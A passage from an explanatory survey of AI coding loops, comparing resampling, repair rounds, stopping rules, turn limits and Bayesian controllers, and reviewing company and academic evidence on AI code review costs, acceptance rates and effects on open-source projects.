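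Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep drawing drafts until one passes. They accepted programs with HumanEval's ordinary tests and then checked them with the much larger HumanEval+ set. Suppose that each draft for a task has probability p of being correct and probability e of being wrong but passing anyway. However many drafts the system draws, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

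p/(p + e).

If p is 40% and e is 10%, the limit is 80%. More drafts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

Across a whole benchmark, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with more attempts. Models usually write a correct program for an easy task within the first few drafts. The remaining tasks are harder, so a draft that eventually passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

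Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program. When that penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit on drafts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this limit may not apply to current ones.

This doesn't fully explain Kadam's result. If a system accepts the first draft that passes, further drafts can only replace failures, so the number of correct programs can't fall. Kadam's system instead generated every draft and used analyser findings to choose among those that passed, so it could choose a wrong program over a correct one.

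Suppose, as an extreme example, that 90% of drafts are correct, that all of them pass the visible tests, and that the wrong ones always have fewer analyser findings than the correct ones, perhaps because they leave out a difficult case. With one draft, the result is correct 90% of the time. With four, the ranker picks a correct program only if all four are correct, which happens 66% of the time. With 16, that falls to 19%.

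The real drop was far smaller, and nobody has shown that missing cases caused it. Open models also wrote their best-of-n drafts at a higher temperature than their single drafts, which can make each draft less reliable. In Kadam's check at the lower temperature, most results stayed within the margin of error, so the higher temperature is probably not the main cause.

With better checking, drawing more samples can keep improving results for longer. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had models check their own sampled answers to reasoning problems, and performance kept improving as they scaled up the process. But *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that when an imperfect scorer guided the search, the results eventually fell behind plain repeated sampling.

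### Paying for a better model

Imperfect tests also limit how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one by resampling. If a strong model's first draft is correct 85% of the time, a weaker model whose accuracy with resampling can't exceed 80% won't match it at any budget. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could never reach GPT-4o's single-draft accuracy by resampling against HumanEval's tests.

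In Kadam's results, the choice of model usually mattered much more than the technique. On BaxBench, gpt-oss-120b produced correct and secure programs 26.4% of the time with one draft and 34.0% with best-of-4, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 58.5% with one draft. On DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 71.6% of tasks in a single run, compared with 54.7% for the earlier V4-Flash. No technique raised any model's DeepSWE score by more than 5.3 points.

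Four drafts cost roughly four times as much as one, so they should be compared with a single draft from any model that costs up to four times as much per task. That comparison should use the measured cost per task, because models differ in how many tokens they write. Across the thirteen models, stronger ones wrote cleaner and more secure code, but not noticeably faster code.

### When repair should win

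After a draft fails, suppose that a repair succeeds with probability r and costs c, while a fresh draft succeeds with probability q and costs d. If the two outcomes are equally valuable, repair is the better next purchase when

r/c > q/d.

The right value for q is the success rate on problems where the first draft has already failed, which is lower than the average. In the example at the start of this section, the model solved half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. After a failed first draft, there is a 90% chance that the problem is a hard one, so a second draft has only an 18% chance of succeeding, rather than the average 50%. A repair that costs the same and works 30% of the time would be a better choice.

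Informative feedback raises r, as human explanations did in Olausson and colleagues' study and test messages naming the violated property did in He and colleagues' experiments. Telling the model only that its code failed gives it little more to work with than a fresh start would, and showing it the failed program may keep it on a bad approach.

Repair also has an advantage when most of the draft is right. If a long program has one faulty function, a fresh draft would have to get everything else right again. If the whole approach is wrong, there is less worth keeping. The share of tests passed, which REx uses, is a rough guide to how much of the draft is right. When a few repairs return nearly the same code, that is a good reason to start again.

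The price of a draft matters most for agents that work on whole repositories. Suppose a fresh run costs $2 and repairing one function costs 20 cents. The repair then needs only a tenth of the fresh run's chance of success to be equally good value. This advantage shrinks if the agent rereads its whole history for every fix, and it disappears if the repair takes another full run.

For short functions with good tests, a few fresh drafts are the sensible default, because each costs about as much as a repair. For larger jobs, a team can compare the two options by assigning failed drafts at random to repair or a fresh start, then recording the cost and the results on hidden tests.

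## When another round stops helping

In most published loops, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before, but this alone isn't a reason to stop. A round that fixes three programs can be better value than one that fixed ten if it costs much less. Whether to stop depends on why the gains are shrinking and how much each further gain costs.

### Why the gains shrink

Suppose 100 programs are wrong. Half contain slips that a repair fixes 60% of the time, and half contain deeper faults that a repair fixes only 5% of the time. Four successive rounds of repair would fix about 33, 14, 7 and 4 programs. The number falls partly because each round starts with fewer wrong programs. A growing share of those programs also have deep faults, so the success rate per attempt falls from 33% to 21%, 13% and 9%, even though neither kind of fault has become harder to fix.

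A loop that repairs only failing programs also makes fewer attempts as failures become rarer, so only the second effect raises the cost of each fix.

Asking the same model again also tends to leave the same errors. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin measured this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), using 30 sets of runs by Claude models on 55 tasks. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 sets failed, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55. The models came from one company and had similar prompts, so a more varied group might do better.

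The same paper gives a short proof that gains must eventually shrink. Let V be the quality of the code on a scale from 0 to 1, let V₀ be its starting value, and suppose round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ, which is greater than zero. After T rounds, the expected quality is at least

V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T.

Quality can't exceed 1, so

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀.

The total gain is limited however many rounds there are, so the gains must approach zero. If a loop starts at 0.83, for example, at most 17 rounds can each add a full percentage point before the score reaches 1.

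The proof doesn't show when the gains will shrink. A loop could add one point per round for 17 rounds and then stop improving, or gain almost everything in the first round. The proof also assumes that every round helps on average, which is often false for loops that can break working code.

The ceiling may be lower than 1 if the model can't reach some solutions with its current tools, and it may rise if the tools change. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script for isolating tests and can then check patches it couldn't check before. When a loop has levelled off, a new source of feedback may therefore help more than another round with the old one.

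### Four rounds on GitHub issues

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured the gains from revision on 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real repository tasks. An agent had up to four rounds per issue, a first attempt and up to three revisions. The researchers tested two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a stronger Claude Sonnet model. For each revision, the agent received either no information about its previous attempt, the previous patch alone, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of issue, model and feedback type five times, for 1,650 runs.

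The table shows the average gain in the best score so far, where the score is the percentage of tests passed. It also shows how often a revision raised the score on tasks that could still improve.

| Model | Measure | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average gain over all tasks | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revisions that helped | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
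| Claude Sonnet | Average gain over all tasks | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet | Revisions that helped | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |

On tasks that could still improve, most revisions did not help, but Sonnet's third revision still helped more than one time in five. The researchers conclude that later rounds mostly change nothing, because the score stayed the same in 80% to 95% of steps from one round to the next. That figure is misleading because it counts many rounds that never took place. The loop stopped once a task passed, and the researchers recorded a perfect score for the remaining rounds.

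At most 2.9% of rounds lowered the score. This probably understates the risk of revision in general, because the loop never revised code that already passed, which is the code a reviewer can damage most.

The study's design could make gains fall in later rounds even without a ceiling on improvement. Solved tasks count as zero gain in the average for later rounds, and the tasks that remain are harder. The loop also stopped revising a program once it succeeded, so the effect of further revision on those programs is unknown.

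Dividing the gains by the number of runs that could still improve partly corrects the first problem. This gives about 38 points for Sonnet's first revision and 16 for its third, compared with 14 and 6 for Haiku. The calculation is rough and assumes the published averages and counts cover the same runs. It suggests that having fewer tasks left doesn't fully explain the decline, but the remaining tasks were also harder.

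The experiment found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, but it was far too small to rule one out. The test had a statistical power of 11%, so it would usually have missed an effect of the size in question. The researchers estimate they would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks for a proper comparison. The result is no reason to stop sending failed tests to the model.

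The choice of model mattered much more. Sonnet passed every test on 71% to 75% of tasks, and Haiku did so on 29% to 38%.

The same team looked for a similar decline in ordinary work, using 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at OnCorps, the company where they work. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of changed lines tended to fall from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, where each commit was about 14% smaller than the last, compared with about 23% in the AI sessions. People also make large changes first and polish later, so the decline isn't good evidence of a limit specific to AI.

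### The cost of each additional solved task

Arimbur's repair results for Llama 3.3 70B show how to calculate costs from the pass rates after each round. The model's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 82.9% to 93.3% over four rounds of repair. Of the 164 first drafts, 28 failed, and each round processed only the programs that were still failing. The last column shows the cost if a loop had no test and had to review all 164 programs in every round, assuming that it fixed just as many and broke none.

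| Round | Programs still failing | Newly solved | Repair attempts per newly solved program | Reviews per newly solved program without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 8.5 | 82 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 55 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 164 |

With a test, four rounds take 72 attempts and solve 17 more problems, or about four attempts per additional problem solved. Without a test, four rounds take 656 reviews, or about 39 per additional problem solved.

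Even if the loop without a test matched those fixes, it would probably also break some correct programs. After the first round, 147 programs are correct. If the second review broke 2% of them, it would break about three programs while fixing two. Breakage rates in the Claude and Codex experiment ranged from about 3% to 12%.

Whether the fourth repair is too expensive depends on the price of each attempt. At one cent per attempt, an additional solved problem costs 12 cents, which is trivial for useful software. If each attempt is a $2 agent run with the same success rate, an additional solved problem costs $24, and the money may be better spent on a fresh run or a better model.

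The rates for single rounds are also very uncertain, because each depends on only one, two or three successes. Taken together, rounds two to four fixed six programs in 44 attempts, or about one in seven. This combined rate is a safer basis for a decision than the apparent improvement in the third round.

### Agents that solve a task and keep working

The figures above treat a round as one request for a revision. Coding agents decide how many steps to take, and they often continue after the code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code agents produced and later ran the hidden tests on each one. In solved runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, the median run reached a correct patch at step 9 and continued for another 10 steps. With GPT-6 Luna, about 36% of the steps in a typical solved run came after the first correct patch.

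Agents spent most of those steps running tests and inspecting files. For most models, only 2% to 6% of the steps were further edits to the source code. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted the wrong version.

These figures overstate what a real stopping rule can save, because the researchers knew the hidden test results and the agents did not. Agents also need to do some checking, since it may find faults in wrong patches even though it wastes steps on correct ones.

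In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested stopping rules that rely only on what the agent can observe. They replayed about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models to compare stopping early with finishing on the same run. One rule submits the patch as soon as the same version has passed the agent's chosen repository tests twice. On 386 new runs with Qwen3.6-27B, it cut costs by 23% and the share of solved tasks by one percentage point.

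Before that experiment, the researchers set two points as the largest loss they would accept, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss. The rule is reasonable for routine work, but letting the agent finish is better for someone who needs every possible success.

The paper also breaks down the loss from stopping early into three factors:

change in solve rate = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the patch later. δ is the share of those later changes that would have repaired the patch minus the share that would have broken it. If r is 80%, u is 10%, and δ is 20%, stopping lowers the share of runs that end with a correct patch by 1.6 percentage points.

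This explains why the same stopping rule can work well for one agent and badly for another. Early stopping lowered the score by 0.3 points with mini-SWE-agent and by 2.8 points with SWE-agent, though both frameworks ran the same model. SWE-agent changed its patch after a pass in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results. A team can measure r and u from its ordinary logs and needs hidden tests only for δ.

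### Limits on the number of turns

A cap on turns is simpler because it doesn't require judging whether the code is correct. A turn is one model call and the action that follows it. Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less: An Empirical Study of Turn-Control Strategies for Efficient Coding Agents*, tested caps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They let each model run without a limit and recorded how many turns it took. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts and told the agent after every turn how many it had left. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the limits were about 44, 52 and 64 turns.

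In some runs, the agent started with a lower turn limit and received one extension if it reached the limit before finishing. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks the agent solved and the total cost.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th, with an extension to the 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |
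| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 25th, with an extension to the 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |

The 75th-percentile limit cut costs by 24% to 68%. Starting with a 50th-percentile limit that could be extended saved another 12% to 24%, and the number of solved tasks barely changed. For Claude, the extendable limit cost $3 more than the fixed 50th-percentile limit and solved seven more tasks.

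The last few tasks solved cost much more than the average. Without a limit, Claude cost $7.80 per solved task, but it solved only five more tasks than with the extendable limit and cost $198 more, or about $40 per extra task. For GPT 4.1, each extra task cost about $49. Gemini solved one task fewer without a limit than with the extendable one, at roughly four times the cost.

These are single runs on 100 tasks, so differences of a few solved tasks could be due to chance. The researchers also priced all input tokens at the full rate, so prompt caching would reduce the dollar savings. They chose the limits from earlier runs on the same tasks, while a team would have to estimate limits from past work.

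The countdown seems to matter. Gao and Peng estimated the effect of a limit without a countdown by counting every unlimited run that exceeded the limit as a failure. With the limit at the 75th percentile, Claude would have solved 63 tasks instead of 71, and Gemini 54 instead of 65. This comparison is harsh, since a tool could submit the unfinished patch at the limit rather than discard it. But a warning costs almost nothing and gives the agent a chance to finish.

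One task shows how extra turns can hurt. A function in the mathematics library SymPy failed to rebuild an object correctly. With the turn limit, Gemini found the cause and added a single check, finishing in 35 turns. Without the limit, it misread the error message and rewrote the constructors of several classes. It then had to fix the errors it had caused, and after 82 turns its patch was still wrong. The researchers suggest that a moderate limit keeps the agent focused. That is plausible, but the two runs may have differed only because they started with different guesses.

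### Cases where later rounds made results worse

Another round can also make code worse, as happened with security when the requests for improvement were open-ended. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a milder decline in a system that writes code to reproduce machine learning papers. The system extracts an average of 164 requirements from each paper. One model checks the code against each requirement, and another plans and makes the revisions. On 20 papers, the average score against a checklist developed with the papers' authors changed as follows.

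| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 52.8% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

The researchers therefore stop after four revisions. They attribute the drop in the fifth to diminishing returns and possibly to overfitting or accumulated noise. The evidence for a real decline is weak, since the study covers only 20 papers and reports no margin of error, and the unweighted share of requirements met fell by just 0.2 points. The researchers also chose the number of rounds using the same papers they report results on, which probably makes the four-round score look slightly too high.

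The limits of the system's own checklist are a better reason to expect the gains to run out. The checklist covered 79% of the requirements used for scoring, so the loop had no direct feedback on the other 21%. About 40% of the system's checklist items were not in the scoring checklist, so some revisions could not raise the score. The refinement loop cost $1.85 per paper and preparing the checklist cost another $3.95, while a first version without either cost about $0.63.

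The decline is clearer when a model repeatedly corrects its answers without a reliable check. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) tested this on maths, logic, general-knowledge and classification questions, not on code. The table shows average accuracy for the small model Llama 3.1 8B over two to five rounds. Reflexion used the correct answers to decide whether to continue, while the other methods relied on the model's own judgement or uncertainty.

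| Method | Has the correct answers | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | No | 53.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| ST CoT | No | 64.2% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| ProCo | No | 56.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 70.5% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 75.5% |

A single answer with worked examples in the prompt scored 64.2%, and none of the three methods without access to the correct answers beat it. Reflexion kept improving, but its access to the correct answers inflates its score. Its accuracy fell as the researchers randomly reversed more of the verdicts it was given. The model is weak by current standards, so the size of these losses may differ in newer ones.

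*Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows the same contrast for code, with very small models of one to three billion parameters. When the loop revised every program, including those that already worked, almost every round broke more programs than it fixed. In one setup, the net change was −6, −7 and −22 programs over three rounds. When the loop stopped on success, the total number of solved problems rose, because the model never revised working programs. These are single runs meant to illustrate the mechanism, but they show that a round with a bad average result may still be worth running on only the programs that fail.

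### Choosing each step by its expected value

The rules so far each use one signal, such as a test pass or a turn count. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals into a probability that the current code is correct, called the belief b. The belief starts at the model's usual pass rate on similar tasks. The controller can then run a lightweight critic, revise the code, run a more resource-intensive full verification, or stop.

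The critics are a syntax check, a small set of public tests and a language model that reads the code. Each makes mistakes, so the controller weighs its verdict by how often it passes correct and incorrect programs. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′ = P(pass | correct) × b / [P(pass | correct) × b + P(pass | wrong) × (1 − b)].

After a revision, the controller uses the measured fix and breakage rates to update b, its belief that the program is correct, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. If a correct program is worth R and verification costs C, verifying now is worth bR − C, while stopping is worth zero.

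A critic is worth running only if its result could change what the controller does next. Suppose R is 100 and b is 50%. A public test costs 2 and passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so a pass raises b to 82% and a failure lowers it to 11%. If verification costs 50, verifying immediately has an expected value of zero, while running the test first and verifying only after a pass has an expected value of about 15.5, so the test is worth running. If verification costs 5, the controller would verify the program whether it passed or failed, so the 2 spent on the test would be wasted.

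Papamarkou and colleagues tested this approach with six models on nine benchmarks, using two sets of costs and a reward of 100 for a correct program.

| Setting | Full verification | Syntax check | Public tests | Model as critic | New draft or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow verifier | 90 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Fast verifier | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

They also varied the reward and the cost of verification over a wide range. Which policy did best depended mostly on the ratio between the two:

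- Below about 0.1, verifying every program was best.
- From about 0.1 to 1, verifying only programs that passed the public tests was usually best.
- At about 1 and above, the Bayesian controller was best.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the controller can win simply by stopping while most of the competing policies continue. When verification costs as much as a correct program is worth, there is nothing to gain from verifying even a program that is certain to be correct. The slow setting has a similar problem, since verification is worthwhile only when the estimated probability that the program is correct exceeds 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5's patches were correct about 21% of the time, so verifying the first one has an expected value of about −69. The paper doesn't compare the controller with a policy that always stops immediately, which would score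 zero and show how much the controller's other decisions contribute.

When a project has informative public tests, a simple rule based on them does as well as the more complicated controller. On short functions, the full hidden tests typically ran in 0.3 seconds or less, while the model acting as a critic took more than a second. Repository tests can be much slower, and one project's suite took about 11 minutes.

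In the paper, a version that plans several steps ahead did clearly better than the one-step version only where a revision fixed at least about 15% of wrong programs. Below that rate, the model fixes too few programs for a long sequence of revisions to be worth planning.

### A stopping rule

All of these methods depend on measured rates. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) warns that an error in the estimated fix or breakage rate can make a harmful round look useful, so that the loop keeps damaging the code. It recommends a conservative choice when the evidence is too weak. A team can follow that advice without building a Bayesian controller:

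1. Run the tests after every version, and stop when they pass. An agent may run them once more on the same patch, but should then submit it.
2. If the tests fail, buy another repair only if f × V > c. Here f is the share of repairs that succeeded at that stage on earlier tasks, V is the value of a correct program and c is the cost of the attempt. A fresh draft or a better model should not offer a cheaper success.
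3. Start again if two repairs in a row return nearly the same code or fail in the same way.
4. Set a limit in advance. Two or three repairs are a sensible default for short functions. For an agent, start at the median number of turns in past runs, show a countdown, and allow one extension to the 75th percentile if it hasn't finished.
5. If there is no test, allow at most one review, and only if past reviews by the same model on similar code fixed more programs than they broke.

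Suppose a repair costs 10 cents and a correct program is worth $1. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if its success rate is above 10%. In the Llama figures, the first repair succeeded 39% of the time and the later repairs 14% as a group, so both clear the threshold, the later ones only narrowly. At 20 cents per attempt, the loop should stop after the first repair.

How often extra rounds repair or break code will change with each new model, and a loop that always stops early produces no data on later rounds. A team can let a small random sample of stopped runs continue past the limit, save every version, and score them all afterward on hidden tests. If the extra rounds fix more programs than they break, and the added successes are worth more than the rounds cost, the limit is too low.

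## What review loops do in working software teams

Working software teams have no hidden tests to show whether a review improved the code. A mistake in a merged change may surface weeks later, and often nobody traces it back to the review that missed it. In the automated loops described so far, a model acts on each comment for a few cents, but in most companies a developer has to read the comment and decide whether it is right.

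For one proposed change, the value of an AI review is therefore roughly

A review loop saves human review time and the cost of the defects it prevents. Its net value is those savings minus the price of the review, the time spent on its comments, and the cost of waiting.

Companies usually publish the price and some measure of how developers respond. The first two terms matter most and are the hardest to measure.

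### What companies report about their own systems

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the most detailed company figures. Up to seven specialised reviewer agents read each merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), and a coordinator removes duplicate and doubtful findings. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets only one reviewer and a cheaper coordinator. In a month of internal use, the system ran 131,246 reviews, which cost $1.19 on average and took a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Reviews of the smallest changes cost 20 cents on average, and full reviews cost $1.68.

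The system reviews a change again each time a developer pushes new commits. The average merge request had 2.7 reviews and 3.3 findings, and cost about $3.25 in tokens. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and each finding takes five minutes to assess, assessing the findings costs about $27, more than eight times as much as the tokens. Five minutes is probably too high because the system repeats unfixed findings, but even at one minute each, the developer's time would cost more than the tokens. Reducing false alarms is therefore worth more to Cloudflare than a cheaper model.

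At five minutes per finding, the total cost is about $31 per change. If a defect that reaches users costs $3,000, the reviews have to prevent about one such defect per 100 changes to break even, not counting any human review they save.

Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of merge requests, but that isn't a false-alarm rate, because the system approves changes that have only a minor warning and developers can ignore a wrong comment without overriding anything.

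Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower and much more expensive product. A review averages $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, partly because agents check the bugs they find to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer defects. Anthropic warns customers that reviewing after every push costs the most. At $20 per review, Cloudflare's average of 2.7 reviews per change would cost $54.

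Cursor, which sells a reviewer called Bugbot, measures whether developers addressed a comment before merging. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that developers addressed 78% of Bugbot's comments and 31% to 63% of those from five rival products. A language model judged whether comments in public repositories had been addressed. Each product had its own set of pull requests, so part of the gap may come from differences between users. Zhao treats every unaddressed comment as a false positive, but some may have been correct but trivial. Developers may also have followed some wrong comments because that was quicker than arguing.

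Repeated reviews can also create new work. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) acknowledge in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Bugbot by default reviews the whole pull request again after each push and may flag code it had already approved. Users can now limit repeat reviews to the new changes.

### An independent count of accepted comments

University researchers found a less favourable response to CodeRabbit, a Bugbot rival. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest without a clear decision. Cursor reported a 49% addressed rate for CodeRabbit.

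The two figures measure different things. Lin and colleagues left out comments without a reply, which were about 91% of the 332,693 they had collected. A developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, so the replies probably overstate how often developers reject comments. The data also end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising.

Developers rejected 35.8% of the review comments about functional defects as invalid, for example because they were false, redundant or out of scope. When they rejected comments about maintainability, the reason was more often a conflict with the team's own practices. A better model might make fewer invalid comments, but avoiding those conflicts requires information about the team.

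In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 45% of respondents frequently saw AI comments that the change's author had not responded to, and 56% reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate comments. A price per review doesn't include the work of handling those inaccurate comments.

A sceptic would need better evidence than these acceptance rates. The most convincing evidence would be a trial in which a company randomly assigns changes to AI review or no AI review, then compares defects, reverted changes and hours of human work over the following months. Engineers could also check a random sample of comments, including unanswered ones, without knowing which tool wrote them. They could plant bugs to get some idea of what the reviewers miss. None of the companies' posts reports such a test.

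### Decision speed in 207 open-source projects

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026. They divided each project's history into three eras. The second began when a language model first joined a review, and the third, the agent era, began when a reviewer agent, which can look up project files and run tools, first joined one.

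The researchers then grouped the projects by how quickly they adopted AI review. For each pull request, they measured speed as days from opening to final decision per thousand changed lines.

| Adoption of AI review | Share of projects | Pull requests with an agent reviewer in the agent era | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Days per 1,000 lines in the agent era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
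| Rapid, starting with language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Rapid, starting with agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The first and third groups became significantly faster, but the second, which used AI review the most, did not. The two groups that improved had started out slower, and all three ended at about the same speed. The slower projects may have had more room to improve, or other changes in the same years may have helped them.

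Large changes also score better on this measure, because a two-day review of 2,000 lines counts as four times as fast as a two-day review of 500. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. Larger changes probably don't explain the whole gain, since the share of pull requests that waited more than two days also fell.

Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in quality, but their measure has little to do with bugs. They counted "review smells", warning signs such as an empty description, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. In the last two eras, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap came from the repeated-reviewer smell, which a project will trigger almost automatically if the same AI tool reviews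 everything, whether or not the reviews are good.

More worryingly, people took part only briefly. When an agent opened the review or several agents joined it, an agent usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The researchers see such summaries as support for the human reviewer, but the summaries could equally be a sign that people had stopped checking.

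Zhong and colleagues call their statistical models "explanatory, not causal". Projects chose when to adopt AI review and which changes to use it on. Over the same period, AI began to write much more of the code. The study can't separate these influences, and it did not count the defects that got through.

### Kleene and the comments a reviewer withholds

A reviewer can save human attention by withholding its weaker comments. Kleene, a system at the Japanese property company GA technologies, does this before the developer opens a pull request. The developer runs it on their own machine, and it starts three kinds of reviewer agent in fresh conversations. One reads only the code, one also looks up outside sources, and one applies rules extracted from the team's past review comments.

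Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied 942 sessions over 65 days. Before reporting a problem, an agent had to judge that it could cause a fault or future maintenance work, that it affected other people writing similar code, and that the reasons would persuade the developer. The agents wrote 13,287 comments, about 14 per session, and Kleene withheld 42% of them.

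The researchers traced 1,799 comments based on the extracted rules. Kleene did not withhold 885 of these, and 190 of those (21%) led to a recorded code change. The 21% is not quite an acceptance rate, because in 51 of the 190 cases Kleene was running in automatic mode, in which it makes the repair itself. In 58 cases another agent had commented on the same line and also had a change recorded, so the rule may have added nothing. Asada and colleagues, who include the system's developers, did not measure token costs, later defects or whether the withheld comments were correct.

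As part of building its rules, Kleene also tested whether a general reviewer would raise the same points as human reviewers. A model reviewed an old change with the human comment hidden and had up to three attempts to raise the same point. It failed for 627 of the 974 comments tested. An earlier step had selected comments worth turning into general rules, so the failure rate for ordinary comments may be different.

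Giving the reviewer those old comments appears to help. In ten constructed cases that needed a comment, the reviewer raised the full problem in three when it had no team knowledge, in eight when it had the original human discussion, and in all ten when it had the extracted rule. In one case, a colleague's request to spell out "opportunity" led the reviewer to flag different abbreviations in new code. The difference between eight and ten could be due to chance, so a team might get most of the benefit without building a system to extract rules.

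More context can also make a reviewer too strict. In five cases where an exception applied, the reviewer demanded an unnecessary change in one case when given no team knowledge, in four when given the original discussion, and in two when given the rule. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a team should record exceptions along with its preferences.

### Tessl's test of up to four rounds

Tessl, which sells a code review tool, tested a full review loop on ten of its own merged pull requests. A model reviewed each change, an agent applied fixes, and the model reviewed it again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the results from *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Rendon Arango, 2026) relative to GPT-5.6 Terra, the model Tessl uses. The second column shows what each model would cost if it used as many tokens as Terra.

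| Model | Cost at Terra's token use | Actual cost per review | Serious problems found, after regrading | Cost per serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Open model A | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Open model B | 0.54 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Open model C | 0.37 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Model C's tokens were much cheaper than Terra's, but its reviews cost almost three times as much because it kept rereading files. It used 156 turns and 5 million input tokens, while Terra used 42 turns and 0.6 million.

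A separate model regraded the severity of all 910 findings. It kept 59% of the reviewers' ratings, lowered 35% and raised 6%. Of the 70 findings the reviewers had rated critical, only six kept that rating. A loop that continues until no critical findings remain could therefore run for several rounds to fix minor issues. But the grader was given only the finding and the nearby changed lines, so it may have underrated faults that depended on other files.

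Ending the loop when the reviewer has nothing more to report risks stopping too early. The cheapest model ended eight of its ten runs by approving the change, even though Tessl had chosen only pull requests in which its production reviewer had found a problem.

Rendon Arango acknowledges the test's limits, including the small sample and the lack of any measure of false alarms. Terra may also have had an advantage because the test used pull requests on which Tessl's existing reviewer had already succeeded. The post doesn't report how much each round added or whether the fixes worked, so it helps readers choose a model but not decide whether to run a third or fourth round.

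### What a test-only loop leaves undone

A loop that stops when the tests pass can still leave a human reviewer with a lot to fix. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human-written patches.

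The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. Some of their objections to the AI patches concerned style or project conventions. Others concerned more serious problems, such as patches that didn't solve the issue or that broke other code.

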